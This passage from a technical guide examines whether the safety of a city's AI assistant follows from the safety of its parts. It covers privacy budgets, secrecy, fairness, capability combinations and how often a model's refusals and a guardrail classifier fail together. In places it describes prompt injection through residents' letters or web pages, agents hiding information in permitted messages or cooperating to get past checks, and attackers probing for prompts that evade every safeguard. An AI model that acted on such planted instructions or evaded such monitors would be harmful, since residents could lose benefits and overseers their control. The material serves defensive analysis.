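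The claim is narrower still in software supply chains. A SLSA build level describes how well a package's build process resists tampering, but it does not cover the package's dependencies. SLSA's maintainers chose this deliberately, since otherwise no package could reach a level until all its dependencies had. The city's classifier may have a high build level and still load a text-processing library of unknown origin, so the city has to check that library separately.

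| Regime | Supplier hands over | Integrator must show | Who checks | What ends the reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable aircraft software (FAA) | Credit claimed per objective, assumptions, tests, known faults | Assumptions hold; remaining objectives met; timing and memory suffice | FAA or its delegates | Any change to the component; possibly an airworthiness directive |
| Shared aircraft computer (DO-297) | Usage domain and user guide | All applications together stay within the domain | Aviation authority | A change, until the integrator has analysed its impact and verified again |
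| Car part (ISO 26262) | Assumed requirements and surroundings, safety evidence | Assumptions match the vehicle | Independent assessor, possibly in-house | A change that breaks an assumption |
| Smart card (composite evaluation) | Certificate, guidance, report for the next laboratory | Software follows the guidance; whole card resists attack | Laboratory and certification body | A change to the product; normally 18 months for the report |
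| Cloud service (FedRAMP) | Authorisation and table of responsibilities | Its own and shared controls work | Independent assessor and federal agency | Loss of the provider's authorisation; a significant change, until assessed |
| Cloud service (SOC 2) | Accountant's report and list of customer controls | It operates the listed controls | The customer or its own auditor, if anyone | End of the period covered |
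| Software package (SLSA) | Signed build record | Record matches the package; dependencies are acceptable | The integrator | A new build; loss of trust in the build service |

### How AI components compare

These regimes rely on conditions that the city's suppliers only partly meet. One is a complete list of the component's assumptions, and the city can't be sure that its list of ten is complete.

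Rushby shows how much work a full list takes even for a small design. Two identical controllers receive the same sensor reading and compute a command, and a checker raises an alarm if the commands differ. He starts without assumptions and uses a model checker, a program that searches a design's possible behaviours, to look for a wrong command with no alarm. It finds four ways this can happen:

- Both controllers fail and produce the same wrong command.
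- The controllers receive different readings, and a fault in one makes their commands agree anyway.
- The controllers receive different readings and both work properly, but the readings happen to lead to the same command.
- Both controllers receive the same wrong reading.

The third case can happen when a bad solder joint weakens a signal so that one controller reads it as 1 and the other as 0. Rushby removes this case by sending the readings to the checker as well. He also proves that the design is correct whenever none of the four cases occurs. This proof is possible because he has a precise description of what each part does when it works and how it can fail. Nobody has such a description of a large language model, so the city can't produce such a proof for its own list.

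Stable interfaces are easier to obtain, at least for models delivered as files. The city can keep the same weights for years and use the digest to confirm that nobody has changed them. The developer of a hosted model might replace the weights without changing the model's name, so the city would need a contract that fixes the version or requires notice of changes.

It is harder to control what passes through the interface. Rushby distinguishes interactions along a path nobody knew about, which partitioning can prevent, from unexpected behaviour along a known path, which calls for monitoring or a protective layer around the component. The city can partition its assistant so that the model reaches the bank-details tool only through the scaffold. But the scaffold has to pass text to the model, and a resident's letter can contain instructions as well as questions. The payment tool is more like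 an aircraft part because the scaffold passes it only a number.

The failure modes of AI models are also less well understood. Smart-card laboratories work from shared catalogues of attacks, and developers of aircraft software trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A model developer can list known ways to trick a model into complying with harmful requests, but can't identify the weights that implement refusal and inspect them for gaps. The 4% therefore summarises how the model behaved on one set of requests, and the city can't use it to work out which other requests would succeed.

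Access to evidence is the condition the city could improve most through its contracts. The classifier's vendor has given the city two rates, but not the test texts or the harmful texts that the classifier let through. The vendor may have good reason to keep these texts private, since they would help an attacker. The aviation and smart card industries deal with this by letting an independent evaluator see what the customer can't. The city could require the same, along with notice of failures that other customers report. The notice requirement wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download anonymously, because its developer has no list of customers to notify.

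Until an evaluator has seen the evidence, the city could follow the Common Criteria and claim less. For example, it might rely on the classifier to catch abusive letters from residents who aren't trying to evade it, but not to stop a fraudster who has studied how it works. The payment tool's own checks, which the city can inspect and test, would have to stop the fraudster.

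## Deciding which system properties follow from component properties

Some of the suppliers' guarantees apply unchanged to the assembled application. Others apply in a weaker form that the integrator can calculate, and some support no conclusion about the application until someone analyses the components together. Five of the city's requirements illustrate the three cases.

| What the city requires | Does it follow from the components? | Reason |
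|---|---|---|
| No single payment exceeds 1,500 euros | Yes | The payment tool rejects larger sums, and no money moves without it |
| The corpus and the adapter reveal little about any one resident | Yes, with a weaker limit | The two privacy losses add up |
| Outsiders can't find out whether the city is investigating a resident for fraud | No | Outputs that are harmless alone can reveal a secret together |
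| Automated checks treat two districts equally | No | The result depends on how the checks' decisions overlap |
| Nobody can divert a resident's benefits | No | Two harmless abilities can combine into a harmful one |

### Rules enforced at a boundary

Computer scientists often describe a system as the set of all the runs it could produce, where a run is a sequence of states. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses this description to define a *safety property* as a rule whose every violation shows at some finite point in a single run and can't be repaired by anything that happens later. One of its examples is the rule that a program may not write to the network after reading a file, which a run breaks as soon as the write happens.

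The limit of 1,500 euros is a safety property too, because a payment of 1,600 euros breaks it as soon as the money leaves. "Every enquiry eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because however long a resident has waited, the answer could still come. The term is narrower than the everyday word "safe", and a safety property need not involve harm.

The payment limit carries over to the whole assistant because the assistant makes every payment through the tool, and the tool cannot pay more than 1,500 euros in any run. The limit still holds if the city replaces the base model or attaches a new adapter, or if a fraudster takes control of the model's output.

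This reasoning fails if money can move some other way, for example through an old interface to the bank that nobody removed, so the city needs evidence of partitioning as well as evidence about the tool.

The rule also has to match what the city intends. A fraudster who wants 6,000 euros can request four payments of 1,500. The city could add a monthly limit for each household. This is still a safety property, because the violation can be detected at the payment that takes the total over the limit. To enforce it, the tool has to keep a record of earlier payments.

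Not every safety property carries over this way. "Every enquiry gets an answer within ten working days" is a safety property, since a violation can be detected by the end of the tenth day, but a tool that can only block actions can't enforce it because it can't produce a missing answer.

### Privacy losses that add up

*Differential privacy* limits how much the result of a computation can reveal about one person. A randomised computation has a privacy budget of ε if adding or removing any one resident's file from the city's past case records changes the probability of any given result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller budget means more privacy.

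Suppose a supplier used these records to generate worked examples for the retrieval corpus, with a budget of 1. The adapter's supplier trained on the same records with a budget of 2. Including the resident's file can make a particular corpus at most e¹ times as likely, and a particular adapter at most e² times as likely. If the suppliers add their random noise independently, the probability of getting both results is the product of the two probabilities. It therefore changes by a factor of at most

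e¹ × e² = e³

The budgets add, so the corpus and adapter together have a budget of at most 3. The sum bound for failure rates in the section on contracts is another loss that an integrator can calculate from the suppliers' figures.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain resident's file is in the records. Studying the corpus alone could raise that estimate to at most about 2.7%, studying the adapter alone to about 7%, and studying both to about 17%. Each supplier's attestation is still correct, but the resident has less protection than either supplier promised.

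The same limit covers anything the assistant computes from the corpus and adapter without going back to the records. But the assistant also has a tool that reads case records directly, and the budget of 3 does not limit what the assistant could disclose through that tool.

The city also has to check that both suppliers protect the same unit, whether a resident or a single letter. If the adapter's budget of 2 is for one letter and a resident wrote five, that resident's budget is up to 10 for the adapter and up to 11 in total. A factor of e¹¹ is about 60,000, which is hardly any protection. If the two suppliers had used files from different residents, nobody's budget would exceed 2.

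### Secrecy

*Noninterference*, a standard definition of secrecy, requires that commands from people with access to secrets have no effect on what everyone else sees. Nobody can check this by looking at a single run. Suppose a resident under investigation for fraud receives the message "your application is delayed". The message reveals the investigation if only people under investigation receive it, but reveals nothing if the resident would have received it anyway.

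Whether one run is acceptable therefore depends on which other runs are possible. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*. A limit on average response time across all runs is another example. The rates in the city's folder are similar, because no single conversation can show that a model complies with 4% of harmful requests.

Research on whether secrecy carries over from components to a system goes back at least to *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988). In an invented example of how it can fail, a city has one program for case files and another for payments, and they exchange confidential messages in both directions. Each evening, each program publishes whether it handled an odd or even number of confidential messages. To hide what it received, each program also sends the other a random number of dummy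 messages, so its published result is equally likely to be odd or even, and both programs keep their secrets when tested alone.

The fraud team sends the case program one message on days when it opens an investigation and none on other days. Suppose the payments program and the case program exchange five messages one day. The payments program publishes "odd". The case program counts the same five messages plus any from the fraud team, so it publishes "even" if the team sent its message and "odd" if it didn't. Anyone who compares the two results can tell whether the team opened an investigation. This works for any number of exchanged messages, because both programs count all of them.

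*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) examines how such failures depend on the connections between systems. If two systems both have one of the secrecy properties it studies, the combined system also has it when the two run side by side unconnected, and generally when one system's output becomes the other's input. Several of these properties can fail when the second system sends results back to the first, as the payments program does. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that the combined system keeps noninterference when there is no such feedback, and gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback.

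The city's assistant depends on feedback because the model uses the result of each tool call to decide on the next one. The city therefore can't rely on the theorem for systems without feedback. McLean's strictest property, separability, does carry over from components to a system with feedback. But in a separable system, public activity can't affect the secret side at all, so the system couldn't send the fraud team a log of what residents had done.

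Running one program after another can also leak information. *Theory Counterexamples*, part of a computer-checked proof, describes two programs, the second of which can start only after the first has finished successfully. If a secret affects whether the first program finishes, an outsider can learn something about the secret from whether the second one starts.

Secrecy also complicates replacing components. The section on contracts described refinement, in which a new component allows no behaviour that the old one ruled out. Clarkson and Schneider give an example in which refinement fails to preserve secrecy. A program outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, chosen unpredictably. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is, so the program meets the policy that the possible outputs don't depend on the secret. A new version that always outputs the secret bit does nothing the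 old version couldn't, but it reveals the secret every time. If the city's classifier vendor releases an update, the city can use refinement to confirm that the payment limit and similar rules still hold, but it has to check secrecy again.

The city can do some of that checking by comparing pairs of runs. One form of secrecy requires that two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same. Clarkson and Schneider prove that checking this is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property of two copies of the system side by side. The city could give two copies of the assistant the same letter, mark the resident as under investigation in only one copy, and compare the replies. It would first have to switch off the random choice of words, which would make the replies differ regardless of the mark. Any remaining difference would show that the mark affects the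 reply, but even a thousand matching pairs wouldn't prove that no letter could reveal it.

Testers can detect some leaks only by comparing more than two runs. Clarkson and Schneider also describe a system that splits a secret into several shares and outputs one share in each run. A tester has to examine all those runs together to detect the leak. Similarly, the assistant could disclose one digit of an account number in each of several conversations, and a filter that examined each conversation separately would miss it.

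The city can avoid much of this difficulty by how it lays out the system. Rushby notes that some security properties require only controlling which components can send information to which others, for instance when all secret information must pass through one component that removes the sensitive content. The city could go further and keep fraud investigation records in a database that no part of the assistant can reach. The assistant then couldn't reveal them, and the city would need evidence only about the separation between the assistant and the database.

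### Fairness

Suppose the city quickly processes only those applications that pass two automated checks, one of income and one of documents. Each vendor attests that its check passes the same share of applications from every district, and each correctly tested this claim on 100 households in the north and 100 in the south.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the income check | 50 | 50 |
| Pass the document check | 50 | 50 |
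| Pass both | 50 | 0 |

In the north, the same 50 households pass both checks. In the south, the 50 that pass the income check are exactly the ones that fail the document check. Each check is fair by its vendor's measure, but no southern household gets quick processing. Neither vendor could have discovered this alone, because the result depends on which households pass both checks. To find it, the city would have to run both checks on the same applications.

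*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that classifiers that are fair in isolation don't necessarily form a fair system. The paper focuses on individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people, and extends the results to many definitions that compare groups. It also identifies cases where the group definitions give misleading signals about a combined system.

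The reverse can also happen. Dwork and Ilvento show that seemingly unfair components can form a fair system when combined carefully. For example, suppose one check passes 60% of northern applications and 40% of southern ones, while another passes 40% of northern applications and 60% of southern ones. If the city sends each application to one of the two checks at random, with equal probability, an application from either district has a 50% chance of passing. An integrator that accepts or rejects components solely on their individual fairness scores could miss this option or end up with the unfair outcome in the table above.

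### The absence of a dangerous ability

A supplier might attest that its component can't do a certain harmful thing, such as take someone's money. This could be true of a tool that changes bank details, because it doesn't pay anything, and of a payment tool that pays only into the account on file. But someone who controls both tools can replace a resident's account with their own and then approve a payment.

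*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a formal version of this observation. It represents abilities as nodes connected by rules. Each rule has one or more inputs and takes effect only when all of them are present. Spera finds what a system can do by starting with the abilities it has, adding the result of every rule whose inputs are all present, and repeating this until nothing new appears. The final set is called the *closure*.

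In Spera's example of booking a trip to Paris, the system starts with two abilities: understanding the request and looking up the traveller's profile. After five rounds it has twelve. The last is offering a discounted package, which requires being able to book a flight, book a hotel and arrange insurance.

A set of abilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Spera's theorem is that two safe sets can form an unsafe set when combined, and the proof needs only three nodes. With the city's tools, they are:

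- D, changing bank details
- P, approving payments
- T, diverting a resident's benefits, which is forbidden

The only rule is that D and P together give T. The closure of {D} is {D} and the closure of {P} is {P}, because the rule needs both. Neither closure contains the forbidden node T, so both sets are safe. The closure of {D, P} is {D, P, T}, which contains T, so the combined set is unsafe.

If every rule had only one input, a combined system could reach only what at least one of its components could reach alone, because anything it reached would start from a single ability that one component already had.

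Spera also measured how often joint dependencies occur in practice. Of 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% had at least one step that needed several earlier abilities together (47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other). An automated rule identified many of these dependencies, and two people checked a tenth of the records. Spera was still planning to repeat the study on two more benchmarks. He works for a company that has a provisional patent on the method, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

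The 42.6% figure shows that joint dependencies are common, so an integrator shouldn't dismiss such combinations as rare. It doesn't show that they are dangerous. Most trips to Paris, for example, require both a flight and a hotel, which is a harmless joint dependency.

The theorem is less new than its presentation suggests. Spera concedes that logicians had already described the same structure and that security specialists have studied combinations of privileges for decades. His claim that an architecture that checks components individually has no formal guarantee of safety as a whole is too strong, since the city's payment limit is such a guarantee. The theorem shows that safe components can form an unsafe system, and an integrator has to find out whether its own components do.

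If someone has listed the rules, the method can find a harmful combination several steps away that a person might overlook, and it runs quickly even on large lists. But it can't discover a missing rule, such as that D and P give T. Identifying such rules is the purpose of the hazard analysis in a later section. The basic method also treats every ability as either present or absent, while a language model may manage a task one time in ten. Spera leaves rules that work only some of the time for future research.

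Removing an ability from a safe set always leaves a safe set, so the city only has to know the smallest unsafe combinations. If D and P form one of them, every set of tools that contains both is unsafe. To check whether a given combination is a smallest unsafe one, one can compute its closure, then the closure after removing each ability in turn, and see whether only the full combination reaches something forbidden. For the city's four tools, this takes five quick computations. Spera claims that this check is coNP-complete, which would mean that probably no fast method exists, but the claim appears to be mistaken. Listing all the smallest unsafe combinations can still take very long, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of abilities.

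### Keeping dangerous abilities apart

If harm requires a combination of abilities, an integrator can also make a system safer by dividing those abilities among components. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) proposes building AI systems this way, using several agents with limits on their information, computing power, authority or tools instead of one model with access to everything. The agents would communicate only through interfaces that the integrator can log, filter or block.

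Hyland and colleagues' main example is an assistant that reads private e-mail, browses the web and sends messages. A web page can contain hidden instructions to find a password in the e-mail and send it to a stranger. They would split these jobs among three agents. One summarises private data, another reads untrusted pages in isolation, and a third sends only approved content. A checker controls what passes between them. The hidden instructions can still fool the agent that reads web pages, but that agent can't access the password or send anything.

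The city could divide its assistant in a similar way. One model, with no access to tools, would read residents' letters and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the type of request and the case number. Another would draft the answer from the form and the case record, but couldn't change bank details or approve payments. This would also limit the damage from a letter with hidden instructions, because a field that accepts only one of eight request types can't hold a paragraph of text.

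Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that local guarantees don't generally imply a guarantee for the whole system. An agent might hide forbidden information in an allowed message. Several agents might cooperate to get around a check, or assemble a harmful set of abilities by delegating tasks to each other. Hyland and colleagues describe modularity without composition theorems as an engineering heuristic, and their position paper reports no experiments comparing divided systems with single models.

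The proposal is compatible with Spera's theorem. Suppose one agent can change bank details, another can approve payments, and both act on whatever the scaffold passes them. The system still has both abilities, and its closure still contains the theft. Separating the abilities helps only when the interface stops someone from using them together.

The city can add such a restriction now that it knows about this combination. The payment tool could refuse to pay into an account that has changed until a caseworker has phoned the resident to confirm the change. A violation would be a change followed by a payment with no phone call in between, and it would be detectable at the moment of payment. The rule is therefore a safety property, like the ban on writing to the network after reading a file. To enforce it, the payment tool needs a reliable record of account changes and phone calls that the model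 can't edit. The rule replaces a claim about what the whole assistant can't do with one that a single component can enforce, but it covers only the combination the city thought of.

### The limits of checking text

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a limit on replacing this analysis with a filter that blocks harmful outputs at the end of the system. The paper calls a filter *exact* if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a text is forbidden.

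A policy that bans a list of phrases is decidable, since a program can search for each phrase. Policies about what a text means or does can be undecidable. Suppose the model writes programs and the policy forbids those that would ever send a payment. Someone could write a program that runs any chosen computation and then sends a payment, so that it sends the payment if and only if the computation finishes. An exact filter could therefore determine whether any given computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

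Every filter for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes, however well it is engineered. If it made only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A filter that blocks everything forbidden therefore also blocks infinitely many permitted texts. Amer and colleagues point out that this can be harmful too, for example if one of those texts is a warning.

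The theorem has narrower consequences than the paper's title might suggest, and the city can't conclude from it that its classifier is bad or even that a perfect one is impossible for its own letters. Real models have a maximum output length, so the set of forbidden outputs is finite and an exact filter exists in principle, although the proof doesn't show how to build it. The theorem also counts possible texts without considering how often a model produces them, so a filter can still make very few mistakes in ordinary use. The proof about harmful instructions assumes a reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, which no caseworker can do.

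Still, a low average error doesn't protect against someone who searches for the mistakes. Suppose one letter in 1,000 comes from a fraudster who gets a harmful output past the filter half the time, causing a loss of 2,000 euros each time. The expected loss is at least 0.001 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 1 euro per letter, however well the filter handles the other 999.

A simple monitor can block every forbidden action and nothing else if the city can specify which actions are forbidden, observe each action before it happens, and stop it. The monitor doesn't have to predict what a program will do, because it checks each action when the program attempts it. The payment limit and the rule about phoning the resident both work this way.

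The city can ensure that the e-mail tool sends messages only to the address on file, since the recipient is part of the action. Misleading advice is harder to rule out because it depends on the message's text, and checking the text at the moment of sending is no easier than checking it earlier. Amer and colleagues recommend stating such a requirement as a tolerated error rate for a stated use and a stated attacker. The city might, for example, tolerate misleading advice in at most 1% of replies to ordinary letters and set a separate limit for replies to people who are trying to cause it.

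## Combining the error rates of model refusals and guardrail classifiers

The city's base model complies with 4% of harmful requests, and its guardrail classifier misses 5% of harmful texts. A harmful request succeeds only if the model complies and the classifier misses it. Multiplying the two rates gives a *joint miss rate*, the share of harmful cases that every safeguard fails to stop, of 0.2%. This figure is correct only if the classifier is no more likely to miss the requests the model complies with than any others. Neither supplier has tested that, because neither had the other's component.

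The two rates also have to apply to the same requests, and six of the ten assumptions behind the city's contracts are still unresolved. For the calculations below, suppose the city has resolved those six and both rates hold for the harmful requests it receives.

### The range the two rates allow

Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the model complies with 400 and the classifier misses 500. None succeed if the classifier catches all 400 that the model complies with, and 400 succeed if it misses them all. The joint miss rate can therefore be anything from 0 to 4%. If the two kinds of error were independent, 20 requests would succeed, or 0.2%.

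In general, the joint miss rate is at most the smaller of the two rates, p₁ and p₂. It is at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative.

Adding equally reliable safeguards widens the gap between the joint failure rate under independence and the worst case. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures coincide perfectly, this happens 10% of the time, and nine of the techniques add nothing.

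### Adding a correlation

Given p₁ and p₂, the correlation between the misses determines where in the range the joint miss rate lies. For each harmful request, A is 1 if the model complies and 0 if it refuses, and B is 1 if the classifier misses the request and 0 if it catches it. The average of A is p₁ and the average of B is p₂. AB is 1 only when both safeguards fail, so its average is the joint miss rate.

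The covariance of A and B is the average of AB minus p₁p₂. The correlation φ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a value that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

joint = p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

For the city, this is 0.002 + φ × 0.0427.

| Correlation φ | Joint miss rate | Share of the model's 400 failures that the classifier also misses |
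|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 16% |
| 0.43 | 2.0% | 51% |
| 0.89 | 4.0% | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 triples the joint miss rate. The highest possible correlation here is 0.89, because safeguards with different miss rates can't fail on exactly the same requests.

The 0.43 is the median that *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports for pairs of language models that judge whether an agent's action is dangerous. The city uses a different pair, so the 2.0% shows only how far off the product of the two error rates could plausibly be.

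### Testing the classifier where the model complied

The last column of the table gives the classifier's *conditional miss rate*, its miss rate on requests that this model complied with. Multiplying it by the model's miss rate gives the exact joint miss rate, whatever the correlation. The city should request or measure the conditional miss rate, because the vendor's 5% mostly reflects requests that the model would have refused anyway.

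To measure it, a tester runs the same harmful requests through the model and the classifier separately and counts four outcomes. Here are invented results for 2,000 requests:

| | Classifier catches | Classifier misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 1,860 | 60 | 1,920 |
| Model complies | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |

In total, the model complies with 80 of the 2,000 requests (4%) and the classifier misses 100 (5%), which matches both attestations. But the classifier misses 40 of the 80 requests that the model complies with, so its conditional miss rate is 50% and the joint miss rate is 2%. Someone who saw only the totals and multiplied the two rates would expect 4 joint misses instead of 40.

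The tester has to run the model and the classifier separately because a classifier placed before the model hides what the model would have done. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, point out that a guardrail's block replaces the model's answer, so a tester can count blocks and model refusals separately in stored responses. In one of their settings, the guardrail blocked 28 of 100 harmful prompts and the model refused another 34. Reporting these together as 62 refusals with the guardrail on would credit the guardrail with more than twice as many as it produced. Even the 28 blocks can overstate the guardrail's benefit, since the model might have refused some of those prompts itself, so Zhang and colleagues also run the model without the guardrail.

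*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured conditional rates for four published classifiers, each set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The test used 647 harmful requests in three wordings: one only implied the aim, one stated it plainly and one stated it bluntly. With the plain wording, the model (Gemma-4-31B) answered 71 of the 647 requests at least once in eight attempts.

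| Classifier | Missed, all requests | Missed, requests the model answered | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 12% | 27% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 11% | 31% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 26% | 61% | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 23% | 65% | 2.5% | 7.1% |

By Karne's figures, the actual joint miss rate is two to three times the product of the individual miss rates, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.16 to 0.35. Karne's pairs resemble the city's pair more closely than Yang's judges do, and correlations in that range would put the city's joint miss rate between about 0.9% and 1.7%.

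The results were worse when the requests only implied their aim. The model answered 340 of these requests, and the classifiers missed between 45% and 96% of those. Adding a second classifier barely helped. Karne tried 21 pairs of monitors, including some monitors that read the model's internal activity. When a pair flagged a request if either monitor did, and was held to the same limit of flagging 1% of ordinary prompts, no pair beat the best single monitor.

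A supplier can publish a conditional figure without revealing its test texts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports how much Llama Guard 3 reduces the model's own violations in several languages, and how much it increases false refusals. A 50% reduction means the classifier misses half of the model's violations. The figure applies only to the model tested, so the city would need its vendor to repeat the test on the city's model with the adapter attached.

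### Why separately built safeguards fail together

Engineers encountered the same problem in *N-version programming*, where several teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote. The method relies on separate teams making mistakes on different inputs. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested this with 27 programs written to one specification. The programs were extremely reliable individually, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than expected if their failures were independent.

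Yang cites two theoretical papers that help explain such results. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make independently developed programs fail together. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests are hard to recognise:

| Type of request | Share of requests | Model complies | Classifier misses | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
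| Hard | 10% | 31% | 41% | 12.7% |
| All | 100% | 4% | 5% | 1.3% |

Within each type of request, the two safeguards fail independently. But their joint miss rate across all requests is 1.3%, more than six times the product of their overall miss rates, because the same types of request are hard for both.

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to programs developed by different methods, for which different inputs may be difficult. Suppose the tenth of inputs that is hard for the model is easy for the classifier, and a different tenth is hard only for the classifier. The overall miss rates are still 4% and 5%, but the joint miss rate falls to 0.08%, below their product of 0.2%. In both examples, the joint miss rate equals the product of the overall rates plus the covariance between the two safeguards' difficulty levels.

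For duplicated hardware, safety engineers often use a *beta factor*, the probability that a common cause makes the second unit fail along with the first. If each of two pumps fails on 4% of demands and the beta factor is 10%, both fail on at least 0.4% of demands, compared with 0.16% if their failures were independent. The city can't look up such a factor for its model and classifier, so somebody has to measure how often the two fail together.

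Safeguards based on language models may also learn the same misleading cues. Karne found that the model and the classifiers treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. As the same request was worded more softly, the internal signal that tracks harm fell in both the model and Qwen3Guard. When Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's internal activity towards its usual pattern for blunt wording, without changing the text, it flagged all of the indirectly worded requests that the model had answered, up from 26%.

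A vendor can partly correct this. When Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, its catch rate on requests the model answered rose from 24% to 89%.

Language is another shared weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu written in a different script. If the input classifier can't parse this text, neither can the output classifier, so the product of their English miss rates is little help in estimating their combined miss rate for Indian users. The city's residents also write in many languages, but the vendor of the city's classifier tested it only in English.

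Buying from different suppliers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Much of the evidence comes from panels of language models that judge answers, which is a different task from blocking harmful requests. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

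In *SynthAVE* (2026), the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and still 0.34 between judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed doesn't eliminate shared errors.

### Rules and judges on 1,119 agent actions

Yang tests whether safeguards of different kinds are less likely to fail together. The test uses 1,119 labelled actions of the sort an AI agent might propose, such as running a command or changing a cloud setting. Yang counts misses on the 560 actions that should be blocked. One of the five safeguards is a set of 174 rules that search the action's text for fixed patterns. The other four are language models that judge the action.

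| Pair | Miss rates alone | Predicted by multiplying | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The judge in the first row missed 59 actions. The rules missed 7 of those, or 12%, close to their overall rate. Another judge missed 29 of the same 59, or 49%, even though it missed only 10.5% overall.

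Yang converts such results into a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*, the number of equally good, independent safeguards that would have the same joint miss rate. For two safeguards, the typical miss rate is the geometric mean, g = √(p₁p₂). Since n independent safeguards with miss rate g have a joint miss rate of gⁿ, the number of layers is

n = ln(joint) / ln(g)

The city's g is 4.5%. Its two safeguards count as 2 layers if their joint miss rate is 0.2%, 1.25 layers if that rate is 2.0%, and 1.04 layers in the worst case, where it is 4%. In Yang's data, any two judges count as about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules combined with one judge count as about 1.9 to 2.1. Pairs of judges from different vendors did little better than pairs from the same vendor.

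The number measures overlap rather than quality, so it can mislead when one safeguard is very weak. For example, a shorter list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the harmful actions, but the list and a judge together would count as at least 1.83 layers even if the list caught nothing that the judge missed.

A safeguard's standalone miss rate is also a poor guide to how much it adds to other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

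There are several reasons for caution about the result for rules and judges. Seven joint misses out of 560 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 2.6%, and Yang's formal tests did not establish independence. The three sets of actions come from the same project as the rules, and Yang works on that project. The rules missed 53% of harmful actions in the set they weren't written for. On another team's set, where every safeguard missed most cases, the misses of the rule-and-judge pairs were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

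A judge's measured miss rate also depends on whether asking for human review counts as stopping the action. One judge's rate was 1.4% if it did and 9.8% if it didn't. The ranges of layers above use the stricter count, and the table uses the more lenient one. One of the judges in the study was also partly a different model from the one requested.

Nobody in the study adapted an action to get past the safeguards. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, so a count near 2 is not evidence that the safeguards would stop such a person.

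The city's model and classifier probably behave more like two judges than a judge and a set of rules, since both are trained to recognise harmful text. The payment tool's checks on the amount and the account are closer to Yang's rules. They don't depend on the wording of a letter, so the city has more reason to expect them to work when the model and classifier both fail.

### When an attacker works on the whole system

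An attacker who can keep trying chooses which requests the safeguards see, so miss rates from a fixed test set may no longer apply. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three quantities that testers often confuse:

| Quantity | What the tester keeps the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | The harmful goal, with prompts tailored to each safeguard | Can an attacker achieve the same goals against each safeguard alone? |
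| Shared failure | The prompt | Do two safeguards miss the same prompt? |
| Whole-system miss rate | Nothing; the attacker targets the assembled system | How often does the attacker succeed? |

The correlation formula applies to shared failure, where both safeguards fail on the same prompt. Shared vulnerability can't replace it, because each safeguard might fail on a prompt that the other would catch. Neither measure gives an upper limit on the whole system's failure rate, because an attacker can search for prompts that get past every safeguard at once. A safeguard that rewrites a prompt also changes what later safeguards receive.

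Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two older open models, using 100 harmful goals and three repeats. On the less cautious model, one classifier did nearly all the blocking, so they also tested the other six without it. Based on the tests of individual safeguards, they predicted that attackers would get past all six on 47% of attempts, but the actual figure was 57%. The best of the six let through 65% by itself, so combining them helped, but less than half as much as predicted. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

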